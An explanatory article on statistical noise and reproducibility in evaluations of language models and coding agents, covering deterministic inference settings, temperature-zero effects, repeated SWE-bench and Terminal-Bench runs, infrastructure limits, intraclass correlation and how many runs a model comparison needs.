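People who run a model themselves can now get deterministic output, but they have to switch it on. In vLLM, another widely used open-source program, this is a beta feature that may reduce speed, according to the documentation page *Batch Invariance*. The developers have tested it on models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They don't list the Qwen model from the Feynman experiment, but they say other models may work. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar mode, also off by default. It also covers temperatures above zero, where the same seed always produces the same answer.

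Commercial services make no such promise. Some let users send a seed, but OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* calls this a "best effort" and says "Determinism is not guaranteed". OpenAI also returns a fingerprint, a code that changes when the company reconfigures its servers. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* warns users of its own service that answers can vary even when the seed and fingerprint match. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reports that the company has marked the seed as deprecated in one interface and left it out of the newer one. Documentation for LangChain, a software library that connects to Google's models, also describes their seed as a best effort.

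According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models return an error if a request sets any temperature other than the default, and temperature zero "never guaranteed identical outputs" on earlier models. Code that sets a temperature can also fail on Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues likewise concluded in *GYROval* (September 2026), a benchmark of cultural values, that no hosted service guarantees deterministic output.

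The variation that remains at temperature zero can change a verdict. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examined language models that grade other models' answers in safety tests. The testing software, from Japan's AI Safety Institute, did not set a temperature for its grader, so the provider's default of 1 applied. At that setting, the grader's pass/fail verdicts on borderline answers disagreed in up to about half of 20 identical runs. At temperature zero, one or two of seven borderline answers still received different verdicts. Those seven were hard cases, so the result does not show how often verdicts would change across a whole test. But using a model to grade code carries the same risk, because the grader adds noise to that of the model under test.

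### Why repeatable output is not the same as a reliable score

On a fully deterministic server, a model run at temperature zero would get the same score every time. Miller argues that this score could still be a worse estimate of the model's ability than an average over random attempts.

The argument starts from the two sources of random error in a score. Let V_tasks be the variance of the model's success probability from one task to the next, and V_runs the average of p(1 − p), the variance from one attempt to the next. With K attempts at each of n tasks, the variance of the score is:

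(V_tasks + V_runs / K) / n

More attempts reduce only the second term, V_runs. Miller's first example is a test of true/false questions. At a temperature of 1, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, so V_tasks is 1/12 and V_runs is 1/6, which add up to 1/4. At temperature zero, V_runs falls to zero, but V_tasks rises to 1/4 because half of the questions now have a success probability of 1 and the other half have 0. The total for a single run is still 1/4, but all of it is now task-sampling noise, which more attempts can't reduce.

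For a test of 500 such questions, the formula gives these standard errors, in percentage points:

| Attempts per question | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| No limit | 1.3 | 2.2 |

Temperature zero can also introduce a systematic error. In Miller's example, it raises the score from 67% to 75% and increases V_tasks about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16. With 500 questions and one attempt each, the standard error is 2.1 points at a temperature of 1 and 1.9 at zero. The greedy score looks slightly more precise, but it overestimates the model's performance at a temperature of 1 by 8 points.

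How much this matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. If the model's users will also run it at temperature zero, the greedy score has no such bias, and Miller makes an exception for this case. The increase in V_tasks matters only for generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, where the tasks are fixed, a deterministic greedy run has no random error. But its score describes one particular set-up, and a different GPU could change some of the verdicts.

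Miller's examples also involve answers of a single token, while a program has hundreds or thousands. Choosing the most likely token at each step may not produce the most likely result. For example, a model might begin a repair in the wrong file 55% of the time and in the right file 45%, and solve the task in 20% of attempts after the wrong start and 90% after the right one. At a temperature of 1, it would solve the task in about 52% of attempts. With greedy decoding, it would always start in the wrong file and probably fail every time. On another task, the more likely start may be the better one. One therefore can't predict from arithmetic alone whether temperature zero will raise or lower a coding agent's score, and Bjarnason and colleagues measured the change instead.

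A single deterministic run also doesn't show how reliably the model solves each task. A pass on a task that the model would solve in 55% of random attempts looks the same as a pass on one that it would solve in 99%, although a programmer using the model would soon notice the difference. With batch-invariant kernels, the Qwen model wrote the same text about Feynman 1,000 times, but the method doesn't make that text more accurate than the other versions.

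Evaluators who run their own models can get repeatable output and still measure its variation by keeping the temperature at its normal value, switching on deterministic mode and giving each run a different seed. Anyone with the same software and type of GPU could then reproduce every run, and the differences between runs would show how much the score depends on chance. In deterministic mode, SGLang uses 42 as the seed for every request that doesn't specify one, so an evaluator who repeated the benchmark ten times without setting seeds could get ten identical scores and wrongly conclude that the model has no run noise.

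## Case: ten runs of the same agents on 500 GitHub issues

A coding agent is a model working inside a scaffold. It reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps, each of which depends on the results of earlier ones, whereas a model that answers a contest problem writes one program and stops. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each agent they tested ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified to measure how much its score varied with nothing changed between runs.

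They tested three models that anyone can download:

- Qwen3-32B is a medium-sized general model from Alibaba.
- DeepSWE-preview is a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding agents.
- Devstral-2, from Mistral, is a larger model built for the same purpose.

Each of the three models worked in two scaffolds, making six agents. The researchers wrote the first scaffold, nano-agent, and kept it minimal, so they could be sure that no developer had trained a model on it. The second, R2E-Gym, has more features, and the developers of DeepSWE-preview used it in training. Each agent ran at the temperature recommended for its model (0.6 for Qwen3-32B, 1.0 for DeepSWE-preview and 0.2 for Devstral-2) and again at zero. In total there were twelve configurations, 120 runs and 60,000 attempts, with about 31 tool calls per attempt.

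The table gives the average score of the ten runs in percent and, after the ± sign, their standard deviation in percentage points.

| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
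| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

The gap between the best and worst of ten runs was 2.2 points in the steadiest configuration and 6.0 in the least steady. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym, at its recommended temperature, scored 21.4% in one run and 26.4% in another. An evaluator who ran it once could have published either figure. The best of ten runs is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a company that reported only its best of ten runs would overstate its agent's performance by about 2.3 points.

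Temperature zero did not reduce the variation in any of the six agents. The standard deviations at that setting were between 1.0 and 1.8 points, and four of the six were higher than at the recommended temperature. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If the estimate is 1.5 points, the true value could be anywhere from about 1.0 to 2.7, so these results don't prove that greedy decoding makes scores noisier. But they do show that temperature zero can't replace repeated runs. Besides rounding, the timing of the agent's commands may add to the variation.

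Two runs can have similar totals but different verdicts on many tasks. If an agent solves a task with probability p, two attempts get different verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p). If the tasks vary independently, a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points over 500 tasks means that p(1 − p) averages about 0.11. Two runs would then disagree on about 22% of the tasks, or roughly 110, but most of these differences cancel out in the total.

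*WatchPoint* (2026), a benchmark of web development tasks, directly counts such changes for two newer models at temperature zero. A simulated user gives the agent feedback only after a failed first attempt, so the first attempts with and without this user are two runs under the same conditions. The verdict changed between runs on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) for M2.7 and on 104 of 820 (12.7%) for GLM-5. Scores for single projects, with about 20 tasks each, changed much more. In the worst case, GLM-5 solved 60% of a project's tasks in one run and 25% in the other.

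### How temperature zero reversed a ranking

Ten runs are enough to show whether temperature zero changes the average score. In nano-agent, DeepSWE-preview fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature zero. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is √((1.0² + 1.0²)/10), or 0.45 points, so chance can't explain the 11-point drop. Devstral-2 scored 63.5% at its recommended temperature and 63.8% at zero. The 0.3-point difference has a standard error of 0.6 points, so the experiment detected no change, though it can't exclude one of about a point.

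Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps DeepSWE-preview solve problems. This fits the earlier example of a model that always starts in the wrong file under greedy decoding. The size of the temperature change may also matter, since DeepSWE-preview went from 1.0 to zero and Devstral-2 only from 0.2 to zero.

The drop is large enough to reverse a comparison. In R2E-Gym at the recommended temperatures, DeepSWE-preview beat Qwen3-32B, the model it was built from, by 10.5 points. At temperature zero it lost by 3.1 points, which is more than four standard errors. A researcher who chose temperature zero for repeatability would conclude that the extra training had made the model worse, and more runs would only strengthen that conclusion. For anyone who uses the models at their recommended settings, the temperature-zero comparison is systematically biased towards Qwen3-32B.

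The choice of scaffold had an even larger effect. Devstral-2 solved twice as many tasks as DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, but in R2E-Gym they solved nearly the same share, 34.9% and 34.4%. DeepSWE-preview was trained in R2E-Gym, which may have helped it there. R2E-Gym also stops an agent after 100 tool calls, while nano-agent allows 500.

### How two runs diverge

Before each new command, the model reads the task and everything that has happened so far. Both scaffolds keep the complete history, so the researchers could compare two attempts token by token and find the first difference.

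Runs usually diverged within the first 1% of the attempt. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median point of divergence was token 5 at a temperature of 1.0 and token 56 at zero. For Qwen3-32B, it was token 9 at 0.6 and token 32 at zero. Temperature zero therefore delays divergence by a few dozen tokens in an attempt many thousands of tokens long.

One pair of attempts shows how a small difference can grow. In the task django-9296, a user wants Django's `Paginator` class, which divides a long list into pages, to work directly in a Python loop. The fix is to add an `__iter__` method. Qwen3-32B attempted this twice in nano-agent at temperature zero, and the first 93 tokens of its reasoning were the same both times. At token 94, one attempt continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code".

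The model then searched only the file `django/core/paginator.py` in the first attempt but the whole `django/core/` folder in the second, so from then on it was reading different text in each. In the first attempt it had guessed the right file, but it inserted the new method in the wrong place and broke Python's syntax, so the attempt failed. In the second it looked at more of the surrounding code and put the method in the right place, and the attempt passed.

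Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the opposite verdicts to the split at token 94. A single pair of attempts can't establish that, because each could still have gone right or wrong at many later points. Testing the explanation would require restarting the model many times from each version of token 94 and comparing the success rates. The example shows that two attempts can reflect the same understanding of what the task requires and still get different verdicts because one edit is made more carefully than the other.

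### Solved once, on average and every time

DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, at its recommended temperature, had a pass@5 of 52.9%, a pass@1 of 34.4% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If it had had a 34.4% chance of solving each task on every attempt, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 less than 1%. The real figures are much closer together because the agent never solves some tasks and nearly always solves others. On about 37% of the tasks, it succeeds at least once and fails at least once in five attempts.

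Each figure answers a different user's question:

- Pass@1 (34.4%) applies to a programmer who asks once and takes the patch that comes back.
- Pass@5 (52.9%) applies only to a programmer who can recognise a correct patch among five. The benchmark recognises it with hidden tests, which a programmer with a new bug doesn't have. Choosing one of the five patches at random would bring the success rate back to 34.4%.
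- Pass^5 (15.5%) applies to someone who needs the agent to succeed every time, for instance because nobody will check the results.

If DeepSWE-preview solves a randomly chosen task once, it has a 45% chance of solving it again in all of the next four attempts (pass^5 divided by pass@1). For Devstral-2 in nano-agent, the chance is 77%. One success is therefore much better evidence of reliability for Devstral-2 than for DeepSWE-preview. After failing a task once, DeepSWE-preview has a 28% chance of solving it at least once in four more attempts.

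The study's largest gain from retrying came at temperature zero, where retrying should have made no difference. Devstral-2 in R2E-Gym rose from a pass@1 of 35.4% to a pass@5 of about 60%, an increase of 24.9 points.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new agent scores δ points higher than an old one. She runs each agent n times and compares the two averages. If the scores of single runs have a standard deviation of σ, each average has a variance of σ²/n, and the difference between the averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n).

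The usual test at the 5% level declares a difference when the averages are more than 1.96 standard errors apart. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, random variation would push the observed one below that threshold half the time. To detect a true difference 80% of the time, which is the customary target for statistical power, it has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold:

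δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n)

Solving for n gives:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

which is about 15.7 × σ²/δ². The median σ in the study was 1.5 points. For a gain of 2 points, n is 15.7 × 2.25/4, or 8.8, so each agent needs 9 runs. For a gain of 1 point it needs 36, because halving the difference takes four times as many runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated the number of runs per agent for the lowest, median and highest σ they observed:

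| True difference | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Running two agents nine times each on SWE-bench Verified takes 9,000 attempts, and running them 36 times each takes 36,000. If σ is 1.5 points, one run of each agent would detect a true 2-point gain only about 16% of the time, and the worse agent would score higher about 17% of the time. Two single runs must differ by more than 4.2 points for the difference to be statistically significant.

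The smallest numbers in the table are too low, because the formula treats σ as known. With only two runs per agent, an evaluator would have to estimate σ from those four scores, and the appropriate test would require a gap of 4.3 standard errors instead of 1.96. Borrowing σ from another study is also risky. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build and modify 32 web applications, reports three runs for each of several recent commercial models. The standard deviation of the score was 0.004 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, compared with about 0.025 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Three runs give very rough estimates, but if these were right, comparing two models as noisy as Opus 4.8 would take about 40 times as many runs as comparing two as steady as Fable 5.

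Benchmarks with fewer tasks need more runs, because each run averages fewer verdicts. If the tasks vary independently, run noise in the average score depends on the total number of attempts. A σ of 1.5 points on 500 tasks corresponds to about 4.1 points on 66 similar tasks. Detecting a 2-point gain would take 67 runs on the 66 tasks instead of 9 on the 500, but almost the same number of attempts.

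In the extreme case, a comparison rests on a single task. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran three agents with two models each, 52 times per combination, and scored the finished programs on a million flights the agents had never seen. The typical standard deviation between runs of the same combination was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst combinations' averages. Comparisons based on three runs of each combination put the weaker one ahead 28% to 44% of the time. By a calculation like the one above, telling the agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

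A few repeats can still be enough to show that a lead is unreliable. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a comparison of two agent configurations on five tasks, scored from 0 to 1. In a single run, one configuration led by 0.054, mainly because it scored 0.300 higher on one task. Jarmak then ran each configuration three times. The lead shrank to 0.0035, with a confidence interval that included zero, and the difference on that one task disappeared because it had come from an unusually bad first attempt by the other configuration.

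σ contains no task-sampling noise, so nine runs per agent can show that one agent solves more of these 500 tasks than another, but not that it would solve more of a different 500. The study also used scaffolds that keep the whole history. Many commercial agents summarise old text to save space, and the researchers left the effect of this to future work.

### What repetition on one machine cannot reveal

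If all ten runs use the same computer settings, any effect of those settings is a systematic error that appears in all ten scores. Agents are especially sensitive to these settings because they install software, compile programs and run tests while they work, which takes memory and time.

Anthropic noticed the problem when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the public leaderboard. The benchmark has 89 tasks, each with a recommended amount of memory and processing power, which an agent carries out by typing commands in a terminal. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (Anthropic, February 2026) reports that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

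The cause was the way Anthropic enforced the recommendations. Each attempt runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of a computer. Container software has two settings for memory, the amount it guarantees and the amount at which it kills the container. Anthropic had set both to the recommended figure, so even a brief spike in memory use could end an attempt. The company that ran containers for the leaderboard let them exceed the recommended figure temporarily.

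Anthropic then ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks at six resource levels, from the strict recommended limit to no limit. The score was 6 points higher with no limit than with the strict limit, a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time.

Two effects contributed to this gap. Between the strict limit and three times the recommendation, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of attempts, but the score hardly changed, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Between three times the recommendation and no limit, errors fell by only another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, so fewer crashes can't account for all of the rise. With more memory, the agent could also use approaches that had been impossible, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites.

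Resource limits can therefore favour one model over another. One task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Some models begin by installing Python's standard data science packages, and under a strict limit the container runs out of memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch, which needs far less memory. The second approach has the advantage under a strict limit, but both can succeed under a generous one. Anthropic saw the same trend, to varying degrees, in several Claude models. It did not test other companies' models rigorously.

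Anthropic also varied the memory for 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each. The score was 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. If Claude's scores varied between runs as much as those of the agents in the ten-run study, the standard error of this difference would be about 0.5 to 1.2 points, so the effect is not very certain. The effect is also small, which is plausible because SWE-bench tasks need fewer resources.

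Time limits can matter in the same way. Anthropic's staff had the impression that scores also changed with the time of day, probably because the model's servers respond more slowly when they are busy, but they did not measure this. If so, ten runs in one night could share an error that ten runs on different days would partly average out. Anthropic recommends spreading runs over several days and doubting leaderboard leads below 3 points unless the two set-ups are known to match.

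*Position* (2026), a paper on the weaknesses of coding benchmarks, cites similar results from the company AI21. In more than 200,000 SWE-bench runs, AI21 found that the way it allocated containers changed the pass rate even with the same model and scaffold. Infrastructure problems also kept OpenAI from testing o3 and o4-mini on 23 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*. Those tasks make up 4.6% of the benchmark, which is more than many of the gaps between models' scores.

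### How Terminal-Bench responded

Terminal-Bench first repaired individual tasks, changing 28 of the 89 in version 2.1, released in May 2026. Terminal-Bench (2026) lists eight tasks whose limits were too tight for at least one valid solution to finish consistently. Most agents scored higher on the new version, but it also corrected misleading instructions and outdated downloads, so the higher scores don't measure the effect of resources alone.

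Version 3.0, in July, had 74 new tasks and gave agents the time limit for each. Some attempts still ran out of time or memory. Justin Bauer, who reviewed tasks for the benchmark, writes in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026) that this was visible only after testers looked at agents' behaviour across the whole set. A task that no agent solves looks the same whether it is too hard or its time limit is too short.

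For version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, in August, the developers adopted Anthropic's method. They ran the tasks with far more resources than necessary and then chose limits that did not affect the scores. Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's article, ran the experiments. Every task now has a time limit of eight hours. The developers report that the leading models rarely or never reach it, though Anthropic's Sonnet 5 sometimes did. They also removed eight tasks and fixed 19 others.

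They also changed their version numbering so that people don't compare scores from different set-ups. A new first number, as in 3.0 to 4.0, means that the tasks or resources have changed and evaluators must rerun their agents. A new second number means that only the grading has changed, so evaluators can regrade saved results.

These limits remove most accidental failures, but they also mean that the benchmark measures how much an agent can do with plenty of time and memory. The agents may rank differently for a programmer who wants a repair within ten minutes on a laptop.

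The Terminal-Bench leaderboard now requires repeated runs too. *DeltaSelect* (2026), a paper on cheaper ways to compare coding agents, reports that version 2.1 requires at least five attempts at every task. For version 4.0, which has 66 tasks, the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* gives each score a margin for run noise of between 2.4 and 3.8 points. The σ of 4.1 points calculated above for 66 tasks would give a 95% margin of 3.6 points after five runs, so the published margins are about what the ten-run study would predict. In October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was first with 64.8% ± 3.1 and Sonnet 5.5 second with 61.8% ± 2.9. If these are 95% margins, the difference of 3.0 points has a margin of 4.2, so even with five attempts per task and matched resources, the leaderboard can't establish which of the two solves more of these 66 tasks.

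## Case: sixteen models, 99 problems and five runs each

The error margins on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard cover only run noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticises the benchmark's developers for leaving out task-sampling noise.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both kinds of noise for 16 models. They took the 100 newest free problems, as of 22 March 2026, from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. Each model received every problem five times with a detailed prompt and five times with a minimal one, at a temperature of 0.3. They submitted the Python programs to LeetCode's judge, which runs hidden tests, and counted only an "Accepted" verdict as a pass. They dropped one problem because five requests to GPT-4.1 got no answer, which left 99 problems and 15,840 judged attempts. The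 figures below come from the detailed prompt.

### The variance of a score

With N problems and R runs, the variance of a model's average score is:

(σ_b² + μ_w / R) / N

This is the formula from the discussion of temperature zero, with σ_b² in place of V_tasks ("b" for between problems) and μ_w in place of V_runs ("w" for within a problem). If a model solves a problem with probability p, the average of R independent attempts has a variance of p(1 − p)/R. Since μ_w is the average of p(1 − p) over all problems, run noise contributes μ_w/R. The variation in p between problems adds σ_b². The pass rate on a randomly drawn problem therefore has a variance of σ_b² + μ_w/R, and averaging N such problems divides this by N.

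Suppose σ_b² is 0.15, μ_w is 0.05 and the benchmark has 100 problems. One run gives a standard error of √(0.20/100), or 4.5 percentage points. Five runs give 4.0 points, and unlimited runs give √(0.15/100), or 3.9. A single run on 133 problems would also give 3.9 points.

Zhou and colleagues estimate both quantities from repeated runs. For each problem, their estimate of p(1 − p) equals half the share of run pairs with different verdicts. If a model passes a problem in four of five runs, four of the ten pairs disagree, so the estimate is 0.2. The average of these estimates over all problems is the estimate of μ_w. The variance of the observed pass rates is larger than σ_b² because it includes some run noise, so they subtract μ_w/R from it.

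Wang shows why run noise is better estimated here from the verdicts on individual tasks than from the spread of the total scores. Evaluators often use the spread, as the ten-run study did, but a handful of totals gives only a rough estimate. In a simulation with 100 tasks and five runs, the estimate from the totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual verdicts. However, using individual verdicts assumes that tasks vary independently within a run. If a slow server lowers the pass rate on many tasks at once, only the spread of the totals shows the effect.

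### The ceiling on repetition

The variance with one run is proportional to σ_b² + μ_w, and with unlimited runs it is proportional to σ_b². Repetition can therefore reduce the variance at most by a factor of:

1 + μ_w / σ_b²

Zhou and colleagues call this the variance ceiling. Its median was 1.34 across 14 of the models. They left out o4-mini and a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash because those models' settings were inconsistent. The width of a confidence interval depends on the square root of the variance, so even unlimited runs would narrow the median model's interval by only 1 − 1/√1.34, or 14%. The ceiling ranged from 1.05 for Alibaba's Qwen-Turbo to 1.71 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, whose interval could narrow by 23%.

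The ceiling is low because, on average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems, which left mixed results on only 20.3%.

Other benchmarks have more tasks that a model passes in some runs and fails in others. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran GLM-5.1 five times on 32 scenarios. The model passed 15 in every run, failed one in every run and had mixed results on the other 16. The researchers had picked a model of middling strength so that this variation would show. In the ten-run study, DeepSWE-preview's scores in R2E-Gym at a temperature of 1.0 imply that μ_w and σ_b² were both about 0.11. That gives a ceiling of 2, so repetition could narrow the model's interval by up to 29%.

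Zhou and colleagues used only a temperature of 0.3 and warn that the ceiling may be higher at the temperatures of 0.6 to 1.0 common in pass@k studies. They also expect μ_w to approach zero as the temperature does, but the agents in the ten-run study varied about as much at temperature zero as at their recommended settings. Some of the measured run noise may come from LeetCode's judge rather than the models. About 8% of attempts exceeded the time or memory limits, and the judge can give different verdicts on identical code that runs close to a limit.

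### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, expresses the same split as a share of the total:

ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + μ_w)

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the correlation between the verdicts of two runs on the same problem. An ICC of 1 means that every verdict repeats. An ICC of 0 means that the model is equally likely to solve every problem, so one run's verdict on a problem doesn't help predict the next. The ceiling is 1/ρ, where ρ is the ICC. The median ICC in Zhou and colleagues' data was 0.74.

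Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, recommend reporting the ICC beside the score to show how consistent an agent is. They ran two OpenAI models with web search on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools, with 64 attempts per question. On the hardest questions, GPT-4o was right 6.6% of the time with an ICC of 0.30, while GPT-5 was right 44.2% of the time with an ICC of 0.63. The researchers conclude that GPT-5 is more accurate and much more consistent.

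The second conclusion doesn't follow, because the ICC also depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty for the model. For pass/fail verdicts, the total variance is about p(1 − p), where p is the overall score, which gives 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0.25 for GPT-5. Multiplying by 1 − ρ gives run noise of about 0.04 and 0.09. Two runs of GPT-5 would therefore disagree on about 18% of these questions, compared with 9% for GPT-4o, which is more predictable because it nearly always fails. An evaluator who wants to know how often verdicts change should report μ_w itself.

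### Why pooling the runs gives the wrong interval

Five runs of 99 problems produce 495 verdicts, and it is tempting to put them into the usual formula for a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/495). The formula treats the verdicts as independent, which five verdicts on the same problem are not. For GPT-4.1, which scored 59.6%, Zhou and colleagues calculated these 95% confidence intervals:

| What the interval is for | Full width, in percentage points |
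|---|---|
| All 495 verdicts pooled as if independent | 8.6 |
| GPT-4.1's success rate on new problems of this kind | 18.2 |
| GPT-4.1's success rate on these 99 problems | 4.1 |

The pooled interval is about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for these 99. Pooling gives a variance of (σ_b² + μ_w)/(NR), which divides both kinds of noise by the total number of runs. For new problems, σ_b² should be divided only by the number of problems, N, because five runs on one problem sample only one level of difficulty. The correct variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (R − 1)ρ, which survey researchers call the design effect. With five runs and an ICC (ρ) of 0.74, the factor is about 4, so the interval should be about twice as wide.

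If the results are meant to describe only these 99 problems, the problems' difficulty is fixed, so σ_b² does not belong in the formula. The only random error has variance μ_w/(NR). Pooling counts the differences between easy and hard problems as noise, so it overstates the variance by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ), which is also about 4.

In the researchers' simulations of three of the models, nominal 95% pooled intervals contained the true success rate on new problems only 60% to 72% of the time. Adding runs makes this worse, because the width of the pooled interval shrinks towards zero while the uncertainty about new problems does not.

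*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which every run produces the same verdicts. Suppose one model solves 12 tasks that another fails, and fails 6 that the other solves. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 24% of the time. Ten identical runs turn 12 and 6 into 120 and 60. Treating these as separate tasks lowers the calculated probability to below one in 10,000, although the repeats have added no information. Kübler and colleagues therefore average each task's runs and compare the models using one number per task.

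Other sciences have known about this mistake for decades. Didenko and colleagues cite Hurlbert's name for it, "sacrificial pseudoreplication". It is still easy to make. Mustahsan and colleagues warn against pooling when they explain how to estimate variance, yet they recommend the pooled standard error for an agent's score.

### Twelve of fifteen neighbours

Sorted by score, the 16 models form 15 pairs of neighbours. Zhou and colleagues tested each pair with a bootstrap, which imitates new benchmarks by drawing from the existing one. They drew 99 problems at random, allowing repeats, and used the same draw for every model. For each problem drawn, they also redrew the five runs. They repeated this 2,000 times and counted how often each model scored higher than its neighbour.

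Twelve of the 15 pairs could not be separated at the 95% level. GPT-4.1 led GPT-4.1-mini by 0.6 points and stayed ahead in 57% of the draws, little better than chance. The top three, Gemini 3.1 Pro (86.7%), o4-mini (86.1%) and DeepSeek-R1 (84.0%), could have finished in another order. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite led Qwen-Plus by 5.5 points, but that pair could not be separated either. The three pairs that could be separated differed by between 6.9 and 8.3 points.

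If a pair is unresolved, the benchmark is too small to show which model is better, and a larger benchmark might separate them easily. Models further apart in the ranking are easier to tell apart. Claude Haiku 4.5 came 14th in at least 95% of the draws, and almost every other model's plausible ranks covered two to four places.

The bootstrap captures only random error, so it does not account for differences in set-up between companies. The Claude models had to return their code through a tool call and did not receive the top-p setting that most others did. Gemini 2.5 Flash could write up to 16,384 tokens, four times the usual limit. Any of these differences could have moved a model up or down the ranking in all five runs.

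### More problems or more runs

An evaluator with a fixed budget must choose between adding problems and repeating existing ones. If the total number of attempts is the only limit, it is best to try as many problems as possible once each. Mustahsan and colleagues give the example of 400 attempts on a benchmark where σ_b² is five times as large as μ_w. Four attempts at each of 100 problems give a standard error 68% lower than 40 attempts at each of 10 problems.

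New problems cost money too, because someone has to write them, check the tests and keep them out of training data. Let c_p be the cost of one new problem and c_g the cost of one attempt. N problems with R runs then cost N(c_p + R × c_g). For a fixed budget, the variance is proportional to:

(σ_b² + μ_w / R) × (c_p + R × c_g)

Multiplying this out leaves two terms that depend on R. One is σ_b² × c_g × R, which grows with the number of runs, and the other is μ_w × c_p / R, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the best number of runs:

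R* = √(μ_w × c_p / (σ_b² × c_g))

With σ_b² = 0.15 and μ_w = 0.05, as in the earlier example, two runs are best if a new problem costs as much as 12 attempts, and five are best if it costs as much as 75. Zhou and colleagues calculate that five runs would be best on their own benchmark if a problem cost as much as about 88 attempts. The exact cost matters little, because even if problems were ten times more expensive, using five runs instead of the best number would widen the interval by only 1.3%, and if they were ten times cheaper, by 9%.

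Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main reason to repeat runs on this benchmark is to measure the noise. With one run, μ_w, σ_b² and the ceiling all remain unknown. They recommend a pilot of two or three runs, then using the rest of the budget on more problems. Two runs give only a rough estimate, though. The 95% interval for a model's ceiling was typically 0.54 wide, which is large compared with the median ceiling of 1.34.

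The rule changes for an evaluator who cares only about the problems in the benchmark. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each and a limit of 1,100 attempts, a quarter of the full number. The method gives every task one attempt and 220 randomly chosen tasks a second. If the two attempts disagree on few of those 220 tasks, the missing attempts would probably have changed the score very little, so the confidence interval can be narrow. On LiveCodeBench, this gave narrower intervals than picking 1,100 attempts at random in 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. Some repetition is therefore worthwhile even when most verdicts stay the same, because it shows how often they change.

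### Why repetition helps more in a paired comparison

Wang, a researcher at Meta, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that run noise usually exceeds task-sampling noise, so averaging several runs can make a comparison much more sensitive. This seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues, but their ceiling applies to the score of one model, while Wang studied the difference between two models on the same tasks.

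For each task, let d be model A's probability of solving it minus model B's. The variance of d across tasks is:

σ_d² = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2 × Cov(p_A, p_B)

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the two models' values of σ_b², and the covariance measures how far the same tasks are easy or hard for both models. If B's chance of solving each task were exactly 3 percentage points higher than A's, d would be the same for every task and σ_d² would be zero, however much the tasks varied in difficulty. A benchmark with harder tasks would then lower both scores by the same amount.

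Pairing does not cancel run noise, because each model makes its random choices independently of the other. With R runs of each model on N tasks, the variance of the difference is:

(σ_d² + (μ_A + μ_B) / R) / N

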